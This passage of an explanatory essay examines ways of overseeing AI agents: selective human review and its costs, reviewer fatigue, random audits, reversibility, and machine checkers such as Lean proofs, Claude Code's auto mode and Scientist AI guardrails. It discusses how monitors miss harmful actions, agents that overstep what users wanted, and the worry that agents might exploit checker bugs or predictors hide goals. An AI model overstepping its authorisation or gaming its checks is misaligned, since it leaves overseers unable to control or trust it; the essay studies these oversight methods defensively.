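People may also prefer a plan that isn't the best one. Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did not reliably prefer the plans that helped them complete a task. The danger of training a program on people's approvals therefore applies to plans too. To depend less on the program's menu of options, the engineer could ask a colleague to propose a plan before either of them sees it, or ask a different program for alternatives. Either would take longer, but she would need to do it only once per job.

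### Whether it is still Tool AI

A system that carries out an approved plan is an Agent AI because it selects and executes the actions, while a person has approved only a description of them. Anthropic likewise defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. The role just before observer is "approver", a user whom the system consults only about risky actions or failures.

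Plan mode is close to Tool AI until the user approves a plan. Before then, the agent can read but not act, and the user can question, change or reject its proposal. Approval replaces `report(best)` with `execute(best)`, a step that Karnofsky's design was meant to leave to people. The user can still compare plans before approving one, and perhaps test one on a small scale, but loses the assurance that nothing will happen unless a person does it.

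How much the engineer loses depends on what the machine still has to decide. If the plan is a complete list of valve settings, a simple timer could apply them, and the program that wrote the list could remain a tool. Karnofsky allowed for this when he suggested that people could carry out an acceptable policy by other means. But a fixed list cannot respond to a burst main. If the plan is instead to reduce leakage while keeping the hydrants working, the program has to choose every setting, and the engineer is approving settings it has not yet chosen.

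## Response two: people review only selected decisions

Under selective review, a person still judges individual decisions, but only some of them. A fixed rule or another program picks out decisions that look risky for the reviewer, perhaps along with a random sample of the rest. The machine carries out the others at once. The water company's program might change most valve settings by itself but need the engineer's approval before changing a valve that feeds the hospital.

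Karnofsky proposed a narrow version of this in 2012, for a tool that needs more data before it can score its options. In a passage of his critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested that people review the tool's proposals for collecting that data. Programmers could later let the tool skip particular steps of the review, once those steps were clearly working as intended.

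Karnofsky described this as an experimental process, specific to each field. People remove one check at a time based on the program's record, and a good record in one field does not justify removing checks in another. For example, a thousand sensible requests for rainfall figures do not show that a program can set valves. Karnofsky did not say how long the record should be, or how to tell which decisions still need a person.

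### When a check is worth its cost

A company can decide what to review by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that a decision is harmful, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of reviewing it. Let r now stand for the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful decision, not for her time. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × L × (1 − r), but the company also pays c. Review therefore saves money when:

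```
p × L × r > c
```

A 30-second check by a reviewer who earns $60 an hour costs $0.50. Suppose a harmful decision would cost $10,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful decisions, a check pays for itself when the chance of harm is above about one in 16,000. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance has to be above about one in 2,700. For a decision with a one-in-5,000 chance of harm, the first reviewer's check saves $1.60 on average and the second's saves $0.27, which is less than the check costs.

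So a company with poor reviewers should have them review fewer decisions. But the decisions they no longer review are just as dangerous as before, so the company will need some other protection against them.

The cost of a check includes more than wages. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one safe decision in ten, and each refusal causes $5 of extra work, the average check costs $1 instead of $0.50 and the threshold doubles. If other work has to stop while she reads, c also includes the cost of that delay.

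Selective review greatly shortens the earlier job of 1,000 dependent decisions, in which the machine takes half a second per decision and a check takes 30 seconds:

| Share of decisions reviewed | Total time | Compared with no check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 |
| 2% | 18 minutes 20 seconds | 2.2 times as long |
| 10% | 58 minutes 20 seconds | 7 times as long |
| All | 8 hours 28 minutes | 61 times as long |

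Reviewing 2% of the decisions finishes the job ten minutes sooner than spending 20 minutes on a plan for the whole job. But the reviewer has to stay at her desk, because a request arrives after every 25 seconds of machine time on average. If the machine became ten times faster, the job with 2% review would take 13 times as long as the unchecked job, up from 2.2 times. To get back to 2.2, the company would have to cut the reviewed share to 0.2%.

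Current practice follows similar reasoning, usually without the arithmetic. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) surveyed it for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research with a companion report on managing AI agents. They conclude that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommend requiring human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can then check an agent less often if it proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

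Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose guidance Bengio and colleagues cite, gives four reasons to call in a person: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behavior, and a boundary the user has set. High stakes and irreversibility both mean a large L, and unusual behavior suggests that p may be higher than normal. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Bengio and colleagues' research questions still include where such practices work in real use.

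### A reviewer who tires

The rule treats r as fixed, but a reviewer who sees fewer requests may judge each one better. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), the independent researcher Emre Turan modeled this effect using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as actions an agent should never take. Turan deliberately made many of the 125 hard to classify. One command that deletes a whole folder looks alarming but is harmless because of what the folder contains.

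Simple rules gave each clear case a risk score, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. The sorter sends every action at or above a chosen score to the reviewer and allows the others. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests she has already handled:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))
```

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan tried different cutoff scores and counted the dangerous actions that either the sorter or the tired reviewer let through.

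| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions was safer than reviewing all of them. When the sorter sends the reviewer too many actions, her attention runs out before she reaches some of the dangerous ones, but if it sends too few, dangerous actions go through without review.

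Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The formula also includes no breaks for the reviewer to recover, and it treats her as perfect at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A real company can't rely on the percentages in the table either, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, so the safest share to review was bound to be high. An agent that makes one dangerous request in 1,000 would presumably need far fewer checks.

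In the model, selective review could be safer than full review as well as faster. Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous decisions when they see every decision and 80% when they see only a few. Selective review then stops more harm if the sorter finds more than 17% of the dangerous decisions, because 80% of 17% is 13.6%. But the 80% figure is doubtful, because fewer requests do not guarantee more care. In Yan's simulated day with an assistant, people who had written rules to reduce their prompts approved more of the overreach they were asked about.

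### Breast screening with fewer second readings

A large medical trial provides better evidence than a simulation. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that arrangement or to one in which an AI system decided whether a scan needed a second reader. The system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves.

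Some cancers come to light only between screening rounds or in the two years after a woman's last one. Doctors call them interval cancers, and a rise in their number could mean that screening had started to miss more. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported these final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
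| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first three rows come from an earlier analysis by Hernström and colleagues. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The small drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the researchers ruled out a rise of more than 20%, the limit they had set in advance.

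The trial is strong evidence that a screening program can reserve second readings for the riskiest scans. It is weaker evidence for the sorting alone, because the same system also marked suspicious areas and showed radiologists the risk scores, and this help may account for many of the extra cancers found. All the women lived in one part of Sweden, and the trial used a single AI product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

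The radiologists made the final decision about whom to call back. Hernström and colleagues had told them to call back every woman whose scan the system ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false alarms. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women. If they had called back everyone in that group, many more healthy women would have had unnecessary tests.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested dropping only a second check. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial in Spain that went further. Researchers applied two procedures to the scans of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read each scan independently. In the other, an AI system passed low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload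 by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it called back 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate.

Screening is well suited to a sorter. All the scans show the same part of the body, and a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer. Standard screening found cancer in about five of every thousand women, so a trial of this size contains hundreds of cases. A general-purpose agent's decisions are much more varied, and the worst outcomes may never have happened before.

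### What the sorter can miss

Turan's sorter could catch every dangerous action only by sending the reviewer practically all the safe ones too. Turan treated allowing an action that the agent should never take as 50 times as bad as asking one needless question. Under that weighting, and before accounting for fatigue, the best policy was to ask about nearly everything. Replacing the language model with a stronger one helped only slightly. The actions were harder than an agent's usual work, but they included the kinds of cases for which a company most needs a sorter.

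People may not even agree on what the sorter should look for. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did. Either way, a company has to choose how much risk it will accept before it can judge whether its sorter works.

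Rare disasters are a harder problem, because a company has little evidence about how likely they are. If n similar, independent decisions have all turned out harmless, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below about 3/n. Combining this with the cost rule shows how long a clean record a company would need before it could justify dropping a check that costs $0.50 and catches 80% of harm:

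| Possible loss | Chance of harm at which a check pays | Harmless decisions needed to show that the chance is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 160 | 480 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 16 million | 48 million |

A company could collect the first record in an afternoon. At 30 seconds per decision, the second would take 400 hours of checking and the third 400,000. Karnofsky's method of removing review steps once the record shows they are unnecessary therefore works well for small, frequent decisions but helps little with the largest ones. The record also loses much of its value when the developer updates the model or the machine starts a different kind of work, since the new decisions may not resemble the old ones.

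When a decision could cause a very large loss, it is safer to send it to a person regardless of p. The engineer could insist on approving any change to the hospital's supply, however safe the program rates it. This works if the sorter can identify high-stakes decisions. But Knight Capital's disaster began with a routine installation of new code, which a sorter could easily have let through without human review.

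A sorter that judges decisions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several decisions combined. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a password or other secret, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file. Each step might look acceptable by itself. Closing one valve may be harmless when the neighboring streets have another supply, but closing three could leave a district with no water.

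Knight lost an average of roughly $115 on each of its 4 million trades. With the same $0.50 check and 80% catch rate, reviewing a trade that could lose $115 is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about half a percent. A sorter that looked at each order separately could have passed nearly all of them while the firm lost $460 million.

The sorter therefore has to track totals and sequences. The SEC's capital limits already do this for brokers. A water company could limit how many valves the program may close in one district without human approval. For an agent that handles secrets, the sorter could record which files contain them and block any upload that includes those files' contents. Bengio and colleagues cite similar advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group, to look for failures before each action, during it and across several steps. But designers can only track the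 combinations they have thought of, and an agent with many tools can combine its actions in a great many ways.

### Random audits

When a company stops reviewing a kind of decision, it also stops collecting evidence that the decisions are sound. It can still get some of that evidence from random audits, in which a person examines a small share of the decisions that the sorter passed, chosen regardless of how risky they look. Because the choice is random, the audits can reveal kinds of harm that the sorter's designers never considered, and an agent can't learn which harmless-looking actions will escape inspection.

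Audits don't delay decisions, because the auditor can work afterwards. In the job of 1,000 decisions with 2% review, auditing 1% of the remaining 980 would add about ten more to check. The auditor could spend half an hour on each, and the job would still finish in 18 minutes. She is likely to notice more in half an hour than a reviewer does in 30 seconds.

How much an audit finds depends on how often the sorter goes wrong. If the auditor checks a share a of the passed decisions and catches harm with probability r, her chance of finding at least one of k harmful decisions is:

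```
chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − a × r)^k
```

With a 1% audit and an auditor who catches 80% of the harm she looks at, the results are:

| Harmful decisions the sorter has passed | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

Audits are therefore good at exposing a repeated fault, such as a sorter that always treats uploads as safe. The company can then restore the check for that kind of decision, which makes Karnofsky's gradual removal of review much less risky. But audits give almost no protection against a single catastrophic decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggested planting known errors to test reviewers. A company could also plant rare, serious cases to see whether the sorter flags them, although this would test only for dangers that somebody had imagined.

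### Decisions that people can undo

An audit that finds harm after the fact is most useful if people can still reverse the harm. Reversibility lowers L, so fewer decisions need a check beforehand. Suppose an agent deletes records worth $10,000, and a check that costs $0.50 catches 80% of harm. If the company has no backup, the check pays for itself when the chance of a wrongful deletion is above one in 16,000. If the company can restore the records from a backup for $50, that chance has to be above one in 80.

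That calculation assumes that somebody always notices the deletion before the backup expires. With h for the chance that they notice in time and u for the cost of undoing the damage, the expected loss from a harmful decision is:

```
expected loss = h × u + (1 − h) × L
```

If people notice the deletion nine times in ten, the expected loss is $1,045, and a check is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above about one in 1,700. Most of that loss comes from the one case in ten that nobody notices, so the company might gain more from a daily report of what the agent has deleted than from a cheaper way to restore files.

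Undoing a single action is often hard because later actions may depend on it. If an agent renames a database and then updates twenty programs to use the new name, restoring only the old name breaks all twenty. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit. They also point out that whoever controls the system an agent runs in has to be responsible for reversing its effects as well as stopping it. A stop button would have halted Knight's trading, but Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

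Some effects cannot be undone. A company cannot recall a secret once strangers have copied it, and the engineer can restore the water pressure within minutes but cannot save a house that burned down while the hydrant was dry. Designers can often separate such effects from the work that leads up to them. An agent can write an email, prepare a payment or assemble a file for upload without asking, because a person can still discard any of these. It then waits for approval before sending anything. The reviewer gets one request covering the finished result, and the agent is delayed only at the irreversible step.

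## Response three: machines do the checking

A machine checker is a program or model that approves or blocks another system's outputs in place of a person. It can get faster along with the system it checks, whereas a person needs about the same time to check a decision however fast that system is. Suppose a machine checker takes a tenth of a second per decision. The earlier job of 1,000 dependent decisions then takes 10 minutes, or 1.2 times the 8 minutes 20 seconds it takes without checking. If engineers make both the system and the checker ten times faster, the ratio stays at 1.2. With a human reviewer, making the system ten times faster would raise the ratio from 61 to 601.

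The automatic limits on brokers' orders already work at machine speed, but they catch only what a fixed rule can measure. Three other kinds of checker might judge more complicated work:

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A precise statement and a proof of it | Acceptance or rejection | The statement, the axioms and the checking program |
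| Approval predictor | The user's instructions and a proposed action | Permission or a block | The model's judgment of what the user would accept |
| Harm predictor | A proposed action, its context and a description of the harm to avoid | A probability, which a rule turns into permission or a block | The estimate, the threshold and the description of harm |

### Proofs that a small program checks

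Lean is a computer language in which people or machines can write mathematical proofs. The author supplies a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Nobody has to trust the author, whether that is a professor, a student or an AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as easing a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

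Checking is also fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker takes about 100 seconds to check Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's proof-checking kernel would have rejected a proof with such an error.

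The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, but it applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. That mistake would be noticed, because the statement could not be proved. But a different mistake might make a statement trivially true, and the kernel would accept the proof without flagging it.

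OpenAI's release contained a plainer mismatch. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

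A Lean expert can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly, but some statements rest on many definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions the statement depends on. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

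Proof checking therefore greatly reduces the human work but does not remove it. In this example, people still have to read about 2% of the code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* makes that reading a condition of acceptance. If Mathlib does not already state the theorem, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. The proof must also compile without errors and use only the standard axioms.

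### Guaranteed safe AI

Checking an AI's action by proof requires a statement about what the action will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a general framework for producing such statements, with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where nobody can rule out harm, the proof can still give an upper limit on its probability.

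For the water company, the world model would be a set of equations for pressure and flow in the pipes. The specification might be that the pressure at any hydrant never falls below a set minimum. The verifier would have to prove that the program's valve settings meet that requirement for every level of demand the model allows. Such a proof covers millions of situations at once, which no engineer could do by reading plans, and it would be finished before any valve moved.

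But the proof is about the equations, not the physical pipes. If rust has narrowed a main since the company last surveyed it, a hydrant could run dry even though the proof contains no error. Software is an easier case, but there too a gap can exist between the model and the real system. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. The agents tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November they had covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

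The proofs were clearly worth having, but they apply to the copies, and a copy might differ from the original in some case that no test reached. Andrews and Zhang could at least run the original as often as they liked, whereas a company cannot run a city tens of thousands of times to see whether its equations hold.

Writing the specification may be even harder. A minimum hydrant pressure is easy to state because the model already contains a number for it. It is harder to specify that nobody's health suffers, because the designers would have to define health in terms of quantities that the model predicts. Anything they leave out is unprotected, as the hydrants were when the engineer's scoring rule counted only water and money. The proposal is most convincing for machines that do a narrow job in surroundings that engineers understand well. For a program that plans across every field, someone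 would have to describe mathematically nearly everything people care about, which is close to what the Singularity Institute was looking for in 2011.

### Predicting what people would approve

A checker that can predict what people would accept does not need equations for harm. In his 2019 report, Drexler suggested training models on large collections of text, video and other evidence of what people approve and disapprove of. The models' predictions could then guide and limit the choices of AI agents, without anyone having to write down a complete set of values.

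Claude Code's auto mode is a related system in everyday use. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then decides whether the user has authorized that action. Written rules describe what counts as dangerous and what counts as permission. By default, the checker treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized, even if it would serve the user's goal. When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the work. After repeated blocks, the system stops and asks a person.

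To save time, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the quick pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower pass cut that to 0.4%.

The slower pass also made the system miss dangerous actions more often. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick pass alone. At these rates, if an agent made 1,000 requests and one was dangerous, auto mode would block about four safe requests and have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one. People using the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would be somewhat less likely to stop it and would refuse about 35 times as many safe requests. The comparison is rough because the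 two studies used different actions, but it agrees with Anthropic's later test, in which auto mode caught far more than people did.

Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the check could let risky actions through when the user's intention was unclear or when the model had too little information about the user's systems. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

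Those misses point to a limit of the whole approach, which is that people can approve unsafe actions. The engineer would have approved the low-pressure plan if its summary had left out the hydrants, and so would a perfect predictor of her approval. Training on people's actual clicks would be worse, since users accept more than nine in ten of Claude Code's permission prompts and a model trained to imitate them would block very little. It would be better to train the model to predict what a rested, well-informed person would approve after studying the action. Few records of such judgments exist, and there may be none for plans too complicated for anyone to judge.

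### Estimating the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio's group proposes asking a different question: how likely is the action to cause harm, whether or not anyone would approve of it? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One of its uses would be as a guardrail for another AI. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will lead to harm, and a simple rule decides:

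```
block the action if P(harm | action, context) > C
```

People choose the threshold C and describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the system can consider several readings and point to the option that is safe under all of them. A proof checker can't do this, but it provides a proof, while the system provides only an estimate.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails of this kind on a simulated agent that could earn rewards or die. One guardrail considered a range of plausible theories about the world and used the most pessimistic. On its most cautious setting, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned very little. On its loosest setting, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when C, the risk level above which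 it rejected an action, was 0.1. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 10% risk of disaster, has an 88% chance of at least one disaster.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, refine the rule so that it measures only what an answer adds to the danger. It uses log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

```
rise = log-odds(harm if the answer goes out) − log-odds(harm if it does not)
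withhold the answer if rise ≥ α
```

Suppose the engineer asks how far she can lower the pressure, and the harm is a fire that the brigade cannot put out. Without an answer, the chance of such a fire this year is 1 in 10,000. If the answer would raise it to 1 in 1,000, the rise is 2.3, and with α set at 1 the system withholds the answer. If the answer would raise it only to 1.5 in 10,000, the rise is 0.4 and the system gives the answer. In a city where such fires were already common, the earlier rule might block every answer, including those that would not change the risk.

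The refined rule assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. That is usually true when a program is answering a question, but if a water main bursts at 3 a.m. and the guardrail stops the program from closing the valves, the street floods. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis and a cautious default action. They also distinguish the limit on each answer's risk from a limit on the total, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If 1,000 answers each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000.

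#### Why the predictor might be honest

A guardrail would be useless if the predictor had goals of its own that led it to call dangerous actions safe. The 2026 paper tries to prevent this in two ways during training. First, the designers convert ordinary text into records of who said what. The predictor is trained on the fact that someone claimed X and must estimate separately whether X is true, which makes it less likely to adopt the goals and opinions of the people who wrote the text. Second, the training rewards predictions only for agreeing with the evidence, never for what happens after people receive them. As with Drexler's adviser, the predictor is meant to gain nothing from having its output accepted, or from any other outcome.

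The paper's main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

```
P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones that fit the evidence equally well. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

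The argument for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For instance, the predictor could do lasting damage to thousands of users only if it consistently labeled dangerous answers as safe, in the right places, while remaining accurate about nearly everything else. Random errors would almost never line up that way. The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training favors those particular errors.

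Both arguments are plausible, but the paper concedes that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The theorem also covers only hidden goals inside the predictor. It does not cover an honest predictor that underestimates a risk because its data are poor, a person who misuses an honest predictor, or the safety of an agent built around one. For a water company with an outdated map of its pipes, poor data may well be the most likely reason for the guardrail to fail.

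People still have to decide what counts as harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this a very difficult question and do not resolve it. They add that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for a guardrail, because the predictor is not trained to search for gaps in it. However, the agent whose plans the guardrail checks may still try many plans until one passes, and the theorem does not cover that agent.

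#### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars more, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero's first product will be a guardrail that blocks other companies' systems when the risk of an action crosses a threshold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

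So far LawZero has mainly published theory. When LawZero released the safety case in July 2026, its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) called Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced systems. The research LawZero listed in late November also included a design overview and experiments in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity. The list contained no measurements of how much harm a Scientist AI guardrail stops or how many safe actions it blocks. The safety case gives requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but no finished method, and leaves much of the testing to future work.

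It is also unclear whether the guardrail would be fast enough. The design allows the predictor to answer immediately or to generate several chains of explanation and average over them. Averaging should be more reliable on unfamiliar questions, but it requires more computing, and if the guardrail takes longer than the agent it checks, the agent will have to wait for it.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

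A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Let p be the chance that the proposer makes a harmful proposal, m₁ the chance that the first checker misses it, and m₂ the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*:

```
chance that harm gets through = p × m₁ × m₂
```

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and each of two checkers misses 10% of harmful proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, one proposal in 100,000 is harmful and gets past both. If the second checker misses half of what the first missed, the figure is one in 20,000. If they make the same mistakes, it is one in 10,000, and the second checker adds nothing.

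The model that proposes an action and the model that checks it are often similar. When auto mode launched, one Claude model was checking the work of another. Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, such as treating the demolished reservoir as if it still exists. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives some reason for concern about monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harm. In one set of comparisons, these monitors caught roughly 22% to 30% of harmful requests. At the same rate of false alarms, none of them did better on average than the model's own tendency to refuse. The monitors and the model may have missed different requests, but the results give little support to the hope that a monitor will catch harmful requests that the model misses.

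People and machines can also share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure comes from just six refusals, but it suggests that some commands look harmless to almost any checker.

Designers can reduce this overlap by giving the checker different information. Auto mode's checker does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect its decision. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions made the checker worse at spotting agents that overstepped. But the checker sometimes lacks a fact it needs, such as where the agent found a file's name. Using a different company's model, or one trained differently, as Scientist AI would be, might also help, though nobody has measured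 by how much.

Formal proof is the best answer to this objection. The kernel checks the proof by fixed rules that don't depend on any assumptions about reservoirs, so the author's mistakes about them don't affect the check. But the same mistakes can also be in the statement being proved. If the same AI writes both the proof and the specification, and leaves the hydrants out of the specification, the kernel will accept a valid proof that the plan meets the specification, even if the plan is unsafe.

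### Who checks the checker

Even a kernel can contain bugs. In July 2026 the programmer Ramana Kumar produced an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and a separately written checker also accepted it (Paulson 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Paulson, who has long experience with rival proof systems, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof system's own kernel had missed.

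Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. De Moura writes that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, called con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel never accepts a contradiction. A second version uses another programming language, because two compilers are unlikely to have the same fault. Users still have to trust the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the consistency of standard set theory, which that proof assumes. But both are fixed, so specialists can examine them for years, and every submitted proof benefits from that work.

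Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians soon used the new kernel, con-leche, to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who supervised the kernel's creation, had heard worries that AI agents might look for bugs in the checker instead of proving what people asked. He had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

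A learned checker has no small core that specialists can read. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could guard the first, but a copy trained in the same way would probably share its errors. People can instead test the checker on cases where they know the answer. They do this before anyone uses the system, so it delays no decisions, and a careful person can spend an hour on a single case.

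Enough realistic test cases are hard to find. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which agents did something their users did not want, but such cases are rare. The system missed nine of the 52, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Invented cases are easier to collect, but they test only for dangers that somebody thought of. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The developers also have to repeat the work whenever they change the checker or the agent, because a checker that caught the old kinds of mistakes may miss new ones.

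### Whether a machine check leaves any Tool AI

Karnofsky's program ended with `report(best)`, whereas a program with a machine checker ends with something like `if check(best): execute(best)`. However good the check is, the second program acts without needing a person to agree first, so it is an Agent AI.

Some uses of a machine checker still leave the decision to a person. OpenAI's mathematics model produced manuscripts, and checking one in Lean has no effect until somebody decides to rely on the theorem. The checker makes the tool easier to use because mathematicians can spend their time on the theorem's statement instead of the proof. The water company could work the same way. A program would reject every plan that failed the hydrant test, and the engineer would choose among the rest. She would still be the slowest step, but she would have fewer bad plans to read.

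Scientist AI by itself is also close to what Karnofsky wanted. It calculates and displays an answer, and its training is meant to give it no interest in how people respond. Tallinn's objection applies to it too, since a short program could turn its predictions into actions, and LawZero intends to connect it to agents. Its designers want the parts that act to be separate code that people can inspect, and they want to use the predictor's estimates to determine what that code may do.

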